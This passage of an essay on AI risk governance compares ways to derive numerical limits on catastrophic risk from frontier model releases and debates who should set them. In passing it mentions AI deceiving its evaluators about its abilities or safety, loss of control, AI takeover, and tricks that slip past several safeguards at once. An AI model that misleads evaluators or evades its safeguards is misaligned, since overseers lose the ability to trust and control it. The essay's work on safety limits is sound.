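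Companies can defend setting their own thresholds on the grounds that no public standard was ready. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves write that legislatures and other rule-making bodies have yet to agree on a risk tolerance for AI. A company with a finished model had to decide whether to deploy it, and a published framework at least gave outsiders a text to criticise. Anthropic also says it would probably be best for third parties to govern all frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

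This reply explains why companies wrote the first thresholds, but it is a weaker reason for letting them keep making the decision. A public body can judge individual cases without an agreed number, as the Commerce Department did when it made Anthropic withdraw its models. American regulators also licensed nuclear reactors for about three decades before they adopted numerical safety goals in 1986.

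Companies can now say that elected legislatures in California and New York considered deployment thresholds and left them to the companies. That gives the arrangement some democratic authority, though less in New York, where legislators first voted to ban releases that created an unreasonable risk and gave up the ban only in a deal with the governor. Neither law sets how likely a disaster may be before a company has to hold a model back.

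## Ways to derive a numerical limit

Regulators of aircraft, reactors and rockets have published numerical risk limits, which AI laws lack. Koessler and colleagues reviewed how these regulators set their limits and found three main methods: copying limits from other industries, inferring how much risk people tolerate from their behaviour, and weighing costs against benefits. A fourth option is to rely on expert judgment.

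Whichever method regulators use, they first have to decide what the limit covers. A limit for biological attacks alone should be stricter than one for all AI disasters, because it covers only part of the danger. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million per rocket launch from each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which kept the total about the same. Regulators also have to decide what period the limit covers. A limit on harm within 12 months of a release would suit companies' yearly planning, but it would miss an attack by a terrorist who spends three years building a weapon. If the limit covers only the risk that AI adds, it should be an absolute amount rather than a percentage increase, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in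 deaths from sharks.

### Copying limits from other industries

A regulator can copy another industry's limit with only a published number and a reason to think the two industries are alike. Most of the regulators that Koessler and colleagues looked at appear to have done this, and many set the same limit on an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year.

Copying another industry's limit can also save time. Behrens and Özcan point out in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that several industries got risk limits only after a disaster. The United States, for instance, introduced safety procedures for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed.

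The British limits below come from the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014). Most of the others appear in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online compilation of safety standards.

| Event | Highest acceptable probability | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner failure that prevents a safe landing | 1 in 1 billion | Flight-hour |
| Failure of all the wheel brakes on a car | 1 in 100 million | Hour |
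| Harm to the public from an American rocket | 1 in 10,000 | Launch |
| Core damage in an American reactor | 1 in 10,000 | Reactor-year |
| Core damage in a French reactor | 1 in 100,000 | Reactor-year |
| British nuclear plant kills a given member of the public | 1 in 10,000 (unacceptable above this), 1 in 1 million (broadly acceptable below this) | Plant-year |

The aviation figure was derived from an overall goal, which the International Federation of Airworthiness gives as less than one accident from system failures per 10 million flight-hours. Engineers assumed that about 100 kinds of failure could cause a fatal accident in a large aircraft, so each kind was allowed a hundredth of that rate, or less than one accident per billion flight-hours. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) included the figure in its 1988 guidance, which it replaced with *System Design and Analysis* (2024).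 The guidance is not legally binding, and manufacturers may show that an aircraft meets the underlying regulation in other ways.

None of these units fits AI well. If a limit of one in a billion per hour applied to each running copy of a model, a million copies would run for a combined billion hours in about six weeks, so the limit would allow one catastrophe in that time. If it applied to the model as a whole, it would allow one in about 114,000 years.

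A regulator could also arrive at almost any limit by choosing which industry to copy. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly probability of one in a million as acceptable. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels allow only one in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

Limits for individuals are especially misleading when applied to extinction. A one-in-a-million yearly risk of death seems tiny for one person living near a reactor. If AI had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone, each person would face the same risk, but the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year. Regulators therefore usually set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once.

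### Why larger disasters have to be rarer

Under the FAA's guidance, the more severe a failure is, the less probable it must be. In the 2024 version, a failure that slightly increases the crew's workload may happen up to once in 1,000 flight-hours. One that seriously injures or kills a few passengers must happen less than once in 10 million flight-hours, and one that kills many must happen less than once in a billion.

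Part of the reason is arithmetic. If an accident would kill 100 times as many people, it has to be 100 times rarer to cause the same expected number of deaths. Some regulators go further because they consider one accident with 1,000 deaths worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the yearly limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is

10⁻⁵ / N²

so an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be 100 times rarer.

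| Deaths in one accident | Yearly limit with constant expected deaths | Yearly limit under the Dutch rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 8 billion | 1 in 80 trillion | 1 in 6 × 10²² |

A physicist has made a calculation similar to the one in the last row for a real experiment, although the Dutch regulators did not design their rule for that case. In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it could create "killer strangelets". These hypothetical particles would convert ordinary matter into more of themselves until they consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon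 or large numbers of stars. One group concluded that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was below two in 100 million, which it called "a safe and stringent upper bound".

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that bound by the world's population, then 6 billion, and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that the government would never have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the group that produced the bound called this multiplication "absurd". Kent defended it with the principle that a community should dislike a gamble at least as much as a certain loss equal to the gamble's average loss, which is why people buy insurance even though they lose money on average. He also stressed that the figure was an upper bound and that the true risk could be zero, as he thought it was if current theory was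 correct.

Kent then derived his own limit from British radiation guidelines, which accepted at most a one-in-a-million yearly risk of an accident that would typically kill about five people. Scaling this to 6 billion deaths gives a limit of about one in 10¹⁵ per year. If humanity could otherwise survive for another billion years, extinction would also prevent about 10¹⁷ future lives, and counting them lowers the limit to one in 10²² per year.

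Kent acknowledged that limits this strict ignore the experiment's benefits. He also considered the objection that they would halt much of human activity, and replied that nobody had shown this. He added that Brookhaven could have reduced the bound considerably by doing more research before running the collider at full power.

### Inferring a limit from behaviour

Kent's limit is far below the risks people take every day, so some regulators have started from those risks instead. Britain's HSE looked at the danger people accept from common activities such as driving. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared nuclear power with coal, the main alternative at the time. It decided that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of death people already faced from accidents and from cancer. If one person in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, a plant may add a yearly risk of accidental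 death of at most one in 2 million.

A regulator could treat AI in the same way. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or one person in 6,700. If people accept that risk for the benefits of driving, and AI is as useful as driving, the limit for AI would be a one-in-6,700 chance of killing everyone each year, or 1.1% over 75 years. But people choose to drive, and nobody could opt out of an AI catastrophe. Starr estimated that people accept 1,000 times less risk when others impose it, which would lower the limit to one in 6.7 million a year, or about one in 90,000 over 75 years.

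In another version, which Kent discusses, an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risks humanity cannot avoid. The largest natural risk that scientists can estimate reasonably well is the impact of an asteroid 10 kilometres wide, which has a probability of about one in 100 million a year. The limit for AI would then be one in 100 million a year.

This method is weak because people may put up with a risk without finding it acceptable, as Liu and colleagues found for road deaths. The risk from asteroids is even weaker evidence of what people accept, because nobody ever agreed to it. The method also allows each new technology to add as much risk as asteroids pose, so a hundred such technologies would bring the total to one in a million. Like Jones's model, it treats a risk of extinction as no worse than an equal individual risk of death.

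### Weighing costs and benefits

To set a limit from costs and benefits, a regulator estimates what people gain from an activity and decides how much risk that gain justifies. The break-even rule is the simplest version. Koessler and colleagues found few regulators that had done this systematically, with shipping a notable exception.

Shipping regulators began with aviation because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They estimated aviation's benefits from company revenue, calculated the benefit per death, and applied that ratio to ships.

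The same steps can produce a limit for AI. Suppose airlines take in $1 trillion a year and crashes kill 150 people, the figure Noetel used, which works out to $6.7 billion of revenue per death. At that ratio, an AI industry with $500 billion in yearly revenue could cause 75 expected deaths a year, which corresponds to a one-in-107-million yearly chance of extinction. Over 75 years, the chance is about one in 1.4 million.

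Jones's limit of 4.9%, for 10% growth and a γ of 2, is about 70,000 times as high as the shipping method's. Much of the difference comes from how the two methods value a life. Jones values a year of life at $250,000, so 40 years are worth $10 million, whereas the shipping method requires $6.7 billion of revenue for each death. The shipping method is a form of copying, because it assumes that other industries should be as safe as aviation for every dollar they earn.

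Revenue is also a poor measure of how much AI might benefit people. Koessler and colleagues note that a fundamental scientific advance may bring a company little income. A free tutor or a cure that anyone may manufacture could be worth far more than it earns. But revenue measures what customers pay, and many of the people at risk from an AI catastrophe may never be customers.

The regulator also has to weigh the risk of holding back a safe model against the risk of releasing a dangerous one. If a delay costs $10 billion and a disaster would cost $10 trillion, the delay is worthwhile if the disaster it would prevent has a probability above 0.1%. Koessler and colleagues recommend a wider margin of safety for large, irreversible harms.

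### Asking experts

These calculations give limits on yearly extinction risk ranging from one in 6,700 to one in a quadrillion or less, so somebody has to choose between them. Experts could make that choice, or they could name a limit directly.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to set thresholds. It covers eight kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, deception, discrimination and economic disruption, and draws on the research literature and two workshops held in late 2024 with people from universities, companies, civil society and government. A model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as the internet and technical manuals. It reaches the threshold for deception if it can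 substantially and persistently mislead its evaluators about its abilities or safety.

Nearly all of these are capability thresholds or descriptions of harm, with no probability attached. Raman and colleagues show where a probability could go in one example, AI that speeds up machine-learning research by "y%", with a "z%" increase in the likelihood of losing control. They leave both values for others to fill in, so the experts agreed on which events to worry about but did not say what probability of those events would be acceptable.

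When a measurement is uncertain, a company can require either its best estimate or the top of the plausible range to be below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 10-point rise in the share of novices who complete a dangerous task, and a trial finds a rise of 6 points, give or take 5. The model passes on the best estimate, but the true rise could be 11 points. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger trial in such cases. They also suggest a stricter threshold, perhaps halfway to the ability of a human expert, for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw them later.

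Raman and colleagues think no benefit could justify an intolerable risk. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should always count benefits when they set a limit, even if companies that exceed it may not use benefits to justify doing so. The second view is more workable. Almost any powerful technology has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster, so a regulator who rules out certain outcomes absolutely still has to decide how small a chance to ignore.

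### Compton's three in a million

Before AI, the best-known limit that an expert supposedly set on the risk of a global catastrophe came from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might fuse the nitrogen in the air and ignite the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. The project went ahead and exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test in July 1945.

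In a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, rejected this story. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes his 1976 reply that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He later told Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head". In a 1991 interview that appears in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, Bethe said Compton had not seen the calculations and was still worried in 1959.

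The technical record supports Bethe's account of the estimate. Kent found no probability in the scientists' report, and nothing from which Compton could have calculated one. The scientists concluded that burning air would always lose more energy than it could use to keep the reaction going. But at the most dangerous temperature, the loss was only about 1.6 times the usable energy, which they found uncomfortably close. No bomb they were considering could have reached that temperature. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose comments Horgan published, thinks the fear was harder to dismiss in 1945 than Bethe later suggested.

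But Bethe was disputing the risk estimate, and Compton could have set a limit of three in a million even if the true risk was zero. The evidence that he did so is Buck's article and the fact that, as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected her in the three years he lived after it. Kent plausibly infers that Compton probably said what Buck reported, but that doesn't show that he applied the limit during the war. No calculation had produced a probability, so the claim that the risk turned out to be "slightly less" than the limit sounds more like a story he told later.

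If Compton did accept that risk, he accepted about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people. AI Impacts notes that the public knew nothing of the danger until many years later.

### A limit per release is not an overall limit

Compton's limit was for a single project, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. If each release may carry a 2% risk of catastrophe, as high as Aaronson's personal limit, and the risks are independent, the chance of no catastrophe after 35 releases is

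0.98³⁵ = 49.3%

The physicists who declared the collider safe overlooked this kind of accumulation. They wrote that their bound of two in 100 million per ten-year run made it safe to operate the collider for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as the bound allowed, the chance of destroying the Earth over those 50 million runs would be 63%.

A regulator can avoid the mistake by fixing the total first. If the total may not exceed B and there will be n independent releases with equal shares, each may carry a risk of

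1 − (1 − B)^(1/n)

which is close to B/n when B is small. The table compares a total of 1% with the total of one in 700,000 that follows from the Australian aviation benchmark.

| Number of releases | Limit per release for a total of 1% | Limit per release for a total of 1 in 700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 700,000 |
| 35 | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 25 million |
| 200 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 140 million |
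| 1,500 (20 a year for 75 years) | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The risks may not be independent. If all 35 models in the first example shared a single hidden flaw that had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 2% instead of 51%. But the total can never be higher than the sum of the individual risks, so limiting each release's risk to B divided by the number of releases keeps the total within B whether or not the risks are independent.

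The number of future releases is harder to know. A regulator could let each release use half of the remaining allowance. With a total of 1%, the first model may carry a risk of 0.5%, the second 0.25% and so on, and the sum never reaches 1%. By the eleventh release, though, the limit is about one in 200,000. Early models would get most of the allowance even though later, more capable ones may offer larger benefits. The regulator could instead count each year that a model is in use against the total. Companies would then have a reason to withdraw old models, but a model with downloadable weights would use up the allowance indefinitely.

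Somebody would also have to divide the total acceptable risk among companies. An aircraft manufacturer can divide its allowance among 100 kinds of failure because it designs the whole aircraft, but no AI company controls its rivals' models. If five companies each decided that the public would accept a total risk of 1%, and each used all of it, the combined risk would be 4.9%.

Only a body with authority over all the companies could prevent this. Within one country, that could be a regulator that licenses releases. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers model the risks of their systems, independent experts audit the work and regulators compare the results with a limit set in advance. The regulator could subtract each approved model's risk from the national total. But the United States and China both have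 leading developers, so a worldwide total would require an agreement between governments.

The regulator would also need a rule for dividing the allowance among companies. Equal shares would encourage companies to split in two, and shares based on past sales would protect the largest companies from competition. If companies could trade their shares of the allowance, those that found cheap ways to reduce risk might earn money by selling theirs, but the richest company could buy enough to release a very dangerous model. Judging each release separately, and capping how much of the allowance any one model may use, would avoid some of these problems but give the regulator a great deal of discretion.

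### Limits on a risk that nobody can measure

Nobody can directly measure the probability of an AI catastrophe, and Koessler and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against relying on risk thresholds. There are few past incidents to learn from, and scientists have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The necessary information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them.

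Aviation engineers can't observe one-in-a-billion failures directly, but they can calculate how likely they are. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that this method doesn't work for AI, because a model has no separate parts with known failure rates and can fail in ways its designers did not foresee. Safeguards also may not be independent, because a trick that gets past one may get past them all.

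A further problem with very strict limits is that the safety argument itself may be wrong. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* warns that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high when the whole world is at stake. Suppose a company calculates a risk of one in a quadrillion, but there is a one-in-10,000 chance that its reasoning contains a serious mistake, and the risk is one in 1,000 if it does. The overall risk is then about one in 10 million, and a smaller calculated figure would barely reduce it.

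A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates of risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that different assessors judge each step towards a disaster without estimating the final probability.

Rough estimates can still be useful. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend ranges that span about a factor of ten instead of exact probabilities. If the limit is one in a million and the lowest credible estimate is one in 10,000, the regulator can refuse a licence without a more precise estimate. But if the estimates run from one in 100 million to one in 100, the regulator can't tell whether the risk is below the limit. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by at least that much.

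Regulators in other industries also deal with dangers they can't quantify. The FAA exempts emergency exits and similar equipment from the probability rule because it considers evacuations too varied to work out how often the equipment would fail in one. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) allows inspectors to concentrate on the hazard itself when the risk is uncertain. In the 1970s, biologists feared that combining DNA from different organisms could create deadly germs. They paused some experiments, then met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and set rules based on the type of experiment, not its probability of causing an epidemic. They relaxed many of the rules as evidence of safety accumulated.

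Capability thresholds are the nearest equivalent in AI, and a risk threshold can help to set them. Suppose 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has to complete five steps: devising it, acquiring the material, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. If a novice has a 10% chance of completing each step, an average of one in 100,000 attempts will succeed, and the yearly chance of an attack is about 0.1%. Now suppose the regulator will allow AI to add at most 0.1 percentage points to that yearly chance. The chance of completing each step may then rise to about 11.5%, because 0.115⁵ is about two in 100,000. A company can test whether a model exceeds this capability threshold by giving some volunteers access to it and comparing their results with those of a control group on harmless versions of the tasks.

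In this example, the company would need about 6,700 people in each group to distinguish 11.5% from 10% reliably. If the regulator allowed AI to add a full percentage point, the threshold would rise to about 16%, and 460 people per group would be enough. A strict risk limit may therefore produce a capability threshold that is too fine to test, in which case the company should treat a model as dangerous unless the trial shows that it is not.

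The result also depends on the guess that 100 people try each year. With 1,000 attempts, an allowance of 0.1 points would let the chance per step rise only to about 10.2%. The result is still uncertain, but outsiders can examine and dispute the assumptions behind it. They have much less to check if a company writes only that its model gives attackers no "substantial" help.

Because the estimates are so uncertain, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. For example, a company whose estimate exceeded the limit might have to notify a regulator, which could veto the release or let it proceed.

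## Arguments over whose tolerance should count

The methods for deriving a numerical limit produce results that differ by a factor of more than 100 billion, so whoever chooses the method decides how much risk everyone else must accept. Some philosophers think the people exposed to the risk should choose, while some legal scholars would leave the choice largely to experts.

### The argument from consent

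Häggström imagines riding in a taxi with two close relatives as a drawbridge ahead begins to rise. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Writing in August 2025, he compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5. The potential benefits were far greater than five saved minutes, but eight billion lives were at stake instead of four, and nobody knew the probability of disaster. Unlike the driver, Altman had asked almost none of the people he might endanger.

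The argument behind the comparison has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody may expose other people to a serious risk without their agreement.
2. Companies that release frontier models expose everyone to a serious risk.
3. The public has not agreed to this risk.
4. Companies therefore may not release these models.

LeCun would deny that the risk is serious. Häggström replies that developers must show that the risk is small before they release a model, and that they cannot do this with their current tests.

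Others may say that the public has agreed to the risk by using chatbots or by electing governments that allow them. But someone who accepts a chatbot's terms of service has not accepted a risk of extinction, let alone on behalf of a neighbour who never uses AI. Elections are better evidence of agreement, but few voters choose a candidate because of AI. Only 6% of the American voters in Jain's poll put it among their top two issues.

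The premise that nobody may impose a serious risk without agreement is harder to defend, because "serious" is undefined. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small a probability of harm could be and still violate someone's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out that if any increase in risk counts, nobody may drive through a town where other people live. Setting a minimum probability would solve this problem, but Nozick found such a threshold arbitrary, since stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Häggström accepts that there must be a limit. He would not object to a risk of one in 10³⁰, because crossing a street probably carries a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe. He doesn't name his own limit, but says it is far below the present risk from AI, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

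### If everyone had a veto

A patient who refuses an operation does not stop anyone else from having it, but a person who refused the risk of a frontier model could avoid it only by stopping its release for everyone. Even if each of the world's 8 billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objected would be about one in 3,000 (e⁻⁸). Requiring universal consent would therefore in effect ban nearly every large project, and the encyclopedia warns of "a society of stalemates". Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that a weaker rule should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

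A veto over new technology also protects only some people. It would help someone who fears an AI catastrophe but not a patient who will die without a drug that AI might discover. That patient could ask for a veto over banning the technology, and if both people had vetoes, neither releasing it nor banning it would be permissible.

Some philosophers try to avoid the problem by asking what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. John Harsanyi assumed they would have an equal chance of being anyone and would choose the arrangement with the highest expected well-being. Such people might accept an extinction risk of several per cent, as in Jones's model. John Rawls assumed they would not know the odds and would make the worst position as good as possible. If dying in an AI catastrophe is the worst position, they would accept almost no risk. This approach therefore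 leads back to the original disagreement about how much to gamble.

Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, proposes a right not to be exposed to risk, which others can sometimes override. He gives the example of a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden outweigh the total harm to health. The factory's neighbours bear all of that harm but get only a small share of the benefits. The factory would pass an ordinary risk-benefit analysis. Hansson thinks its defenders must also justify exposing each neighbour, and that, barring exceptional cases, they can do so only if the exposure is in that person's own interest.

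This rule would let a single neighbour block a hospital if it were applied to one risk at a time. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks. Anna may endanger Ben by driving because Ben may endanger Anna in the same way, and both are better off than if neither could drive. People can also exchange different kinds of risk, provided the whole system is fair and benefits each person exposed.

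Frontier AI does not yet meet this condition. The public does not expose developers to any comparable danger, so it has to receive benefits in exchange for the risk. In the earlier break-even example, a citizen who lost a job and ended up 1 unit worse off could not accept any risk. If the company or the government paid that person 2 units, their limit would rise to about 1%, the same as for other citizens. Hansson's approach therefore calls for sharing the gains as well as limiting the risk.

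*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) sorts people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide on it, and then looks for troubling combinations of these roles. A farmer who never uses AI and gains nothing from it is only exposed, and so has a stronger complaint than an AI executive, who has all three roles.

### Can a majority consent for everyone?

Häggström concludes that individual consent is the wrong standard for large engineering projects, but that AI companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent". He adds that AI would transform work and society even if it caused no catastrophe. To obtain collective consent, he writes, countries would need elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it.

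Voting removes the veto, but the people who lose the vote are still exposed against their will. Democracies usually justify this by giving everyone an equal say and letting the losers try again. If 55% of voters approve a new airport, the other 45% can try to elect a government that will close it, but no later vote can reverse an extinction. A simple majority therefore has a weaker claim to approve a risk of extinction than to approve an airport, and a country might reasonably require a larger majority or limit how much risk any vote can approve.

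A yes-or-no vote on a finished model would also leave much of the decision to the companies. Voters might reject the model when they would have preferred a different version, such as one that can design medicines but cannot write computer code. Long before the vote, the companies would have chosen which versions to develop, and the public would have had no say in that choice.

A common defence of the race to build advanced AI is that democracies need the technology to resist autocracies. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* notes that Amodei wants democracies to have powerful AI for this reason, but objects that companies are deploying dangerous technology without the people's consent. Amodei could be right that a democratic victory would be better than an autocratic one, and that would give voters a reason to approve the race, but it does not show that they have approved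 it.

### The argument from competence

Supporters of expert control doubt that voters would choose a sensible limit. They argue that a good limit must reflect how likely a harm is and what it costs to prevent, and that laypeople often ignore both.

In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that people with strong feelings about an outcome give too little attention to its probability. In an experiment he describes, the typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of a painful but harmless electric shock, the typical participant would pay $7 and $10.

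Sunstein also asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When the risk was ten times as high, the average answer only about doubled, from $104 to $221. A gruesome description of the cancer seemed to make the students even less sensitive to the probability, but with so few of them that difference could be due to chance.

Probability neglect can also make people too relaxed. In another study that Sunstein cites, 90% of participants said they would not wear a seat belt if the risk of death was one in 4 million per trip. Over 40,000 trips, that risk adds up to 1%. People might dismiss a small risk from each new AI model in the same way. So a limit set by the public could be too high as well as too low.

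Regulators can judge risks better than individuals can because they look at whole populations. One person can sensibly ignore a one-in-500,000 risk of death, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 of them will die. Stephen Breyer, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, proposed in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that a small group of civil servants, shielded from political pressure, should set priorities for risk regulation across the American government.

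The case for expert control is strong when experts have good data. A regulator who knows the crash rates of self-driving cars can work out how many people would die because of a delay, while a voter who has just seen footage of a crash may not consider those deaths. But Sunstein expects people to pay more attention to probability when they can see what they would give up for a precaution. Giving people better information might therefore correct some of their mistakes while leaving the decision to them.

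The argument is much weaker for catastrophic AI risk. Sunstein accepts that people may do well to focus on the worst case when nobody can assign probabilities. Published estimates of an AI catastrophe range from less than 0.01% to 99.99%. A voter who ignores these estimates and thinks only about extinction may not be making the mistake Sunstein describes.

### Facts for experts, values for the public

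Even an expert who knew the exact probability of a catastrophe would not know from that alone how much risk people should bear. A surgeon may know that an operation kills 3% of patients, but the patient decides whether relief from pain is worth that risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* observes that a single patient can overrule many expert physicians. The patient's authority therefore cannot come from knowing more about medicine. Hansson, like Starr, would have experts investigate the facts and options and let others decide.

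Slovic and the legal scholar Dan Kahan criticised Sunstein on similar grounds in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006). They argue that people's views of risk reflect their ideas of a good society, and that a democracy should not simply dismiss these views as errors of reasoning. Sunstein accepts that people reasonably care about more than the number of deaths, such as whether a danger falls mainly on the poor. But he thinks factual mistakes and probability neglect explain much of their disagreement with experts.

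Researchers can test these explanations by giving people the facts and seeing whether they still disagree. After Liu and colleagues showed participants road-death statistics, the participants still wanted self-driving cars to be several times as safe as human drivers. Not knowing the death rate cannot explain this demand, but distrust of the cars might.

Experts make value judgments while estimating risk, so it is hard for a government to divide the work by asking experts for a risk estimate and the public for a risk tolerance. Science News' *Risky Business* reports Slovic's example of choosing a unit of harm. Suppose one medical AI would cause 100 deaths among 80-year-olds with eight years left to live, and another would cause 30 deaths among 20-year-olds with 60 years left. The second would cause fewer deaths but more lost years of life (1,800 instead of 800), and medical knowledge alone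 cannot settle which is safer.

Starr saw a similar problem in adding up injuries. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, he noted that people who care about the burden on each individual think it is worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each, even though the total number of days is the same.

Experts also bring values into the estimate when they decide whether a false alarm or a missed danger would be worse, a problem known as inductive risk. Hansson imagines 1,000 people exposed to a chemical that gives five of them a very rare liver cancer, which doctors would soon notice. Another chemical that raised the rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5% would also cause five extra cases, but the usual total of about 100 often varies by ten or so by chance. A toxicologist could truthfully report that the study had detected no effect. If an AI model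 added five successful cyberattacks to the usual hundred, the increase would be just as hard to detect.

A majority vote still can't settle the facts. A chemical can cause cancer even if most voters believe it is harmless. But experts can make their value judgments visible by reporting deaths and years of life lost separately and giving a range instead of a single estimate. If the limit falls within that range, a public body can decide whether the chance of exceeding it is enough to stop the release.

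This works less well when there are hardly any data, as with an AI takeover. In *Trust, Emotion, Sex, Politics, and Science*, Slovic (1999) argues that scientists' worldviews also influence their judgments, particularly at the limits of their expertise. A public body that consulted only one group of experts might adopt that group's values without noticing. It would do better to consult experts who disagree and ask what evidence would change their minds.

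### The sick, foreigners and future generations

A public body that weighed only the danger of AI would overlook people who might die without it. Bostrom argues for building superintelligence soon largely because it might save these people. The right Hansson describes protects people from risks that others impose, which disease is not. But a government that forbids a company to develop a cure interferes with the patient's chances, so it owes the patient a justification.

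That does not entitle the patient to accept a risk for everyone else. A dying woman may choose an operation with a 30% risk of death, but not a drug with a 1% chance of starting a deadly pandemic, even if the drug is her only hope. Her claim is strongest for medical AI that endangers only the people who agree to use it. If finding the cure required a dangerous general-purpose model, her interest would count alongside those of everyone the model might kill.

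People in other countries are exposed to the same catastrophe but cannot vote where the leading AI companies are based. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would leave about 96% of those exposed without a say. Giving every government a veto would recreate the stalemate among nearly 200 states. An international agreement could instead set a common limit, with more protection for countries that gain little from AI.

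If the whole world had a say in the limit, it might choose a higher risk than Americans would. People in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than Americans are, and in Jones's model poorer people have more to gain from growth.

Future people can neither consent nor vote. Bostrom's estimate of how many people could still live on Earth implies that a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would mean the loss of 10 billion future lives on average. Häggström sympathises with this reasoning but distrusts calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous numbers. He now considers it an impractical detour, because the danger to people already alive is reason enough to act. Waiting would serve future people's interests even if they would eventually want the technology, because a delay of a few decades would do most of them little harm.

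### Limiting developers or following the polls

The argument from consent and Hansson's right both count against letting developers set their own limits. So does the argument from competence, even though developers know their models best. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute cites Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who found that companies that regulate themselves lack independence, have little expertise in ethical questions and mostly represent their economic stakeholders. It also mentions scholars who consider company-led risk management the only realistic option, because governments have less expertise and money. Companies' advantage in expertise and money is a good reason to have them test their models and share the results, but it does not show that they should decide how much risk other people must bear.

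The interests of foreigners and future people also support a limit set by someone other than the company, which can gain from a release while they bear much of the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes this as a moral hazard. Aircraft passengers also depend on manufacturers for their safety, but a manufacturer needs a regulator's approval before it can sell an aircraft. The claims of the sick, by contrast, support a limit that accounts for the harm caused by delay, and they could count against an overly strict regulator as well as a reckless company.

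Following polls directly is justified only if a majority's present preference amounts to consent. Suppose a future poll found that 60% of people would accept a 5% risk of extinction. A government that followed polls would have to allow that risk. Hansson would still ask whether the risk was fair to each member of the other 40%, and Häggström would ask whether the 60% understood what they were accepting. Nobody in the poll agreed to be bound by the result, and people in other countries did not take part.

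Polls can still inform the decision. According to Stockholm University's description of his or her research, one philosopher argues that the strength of a person's right not to be exposed to a risk depends on their own attitude to risk. If so, a regulator needs to know how cautious people are, even if it does not adopt their average answer as the limit.

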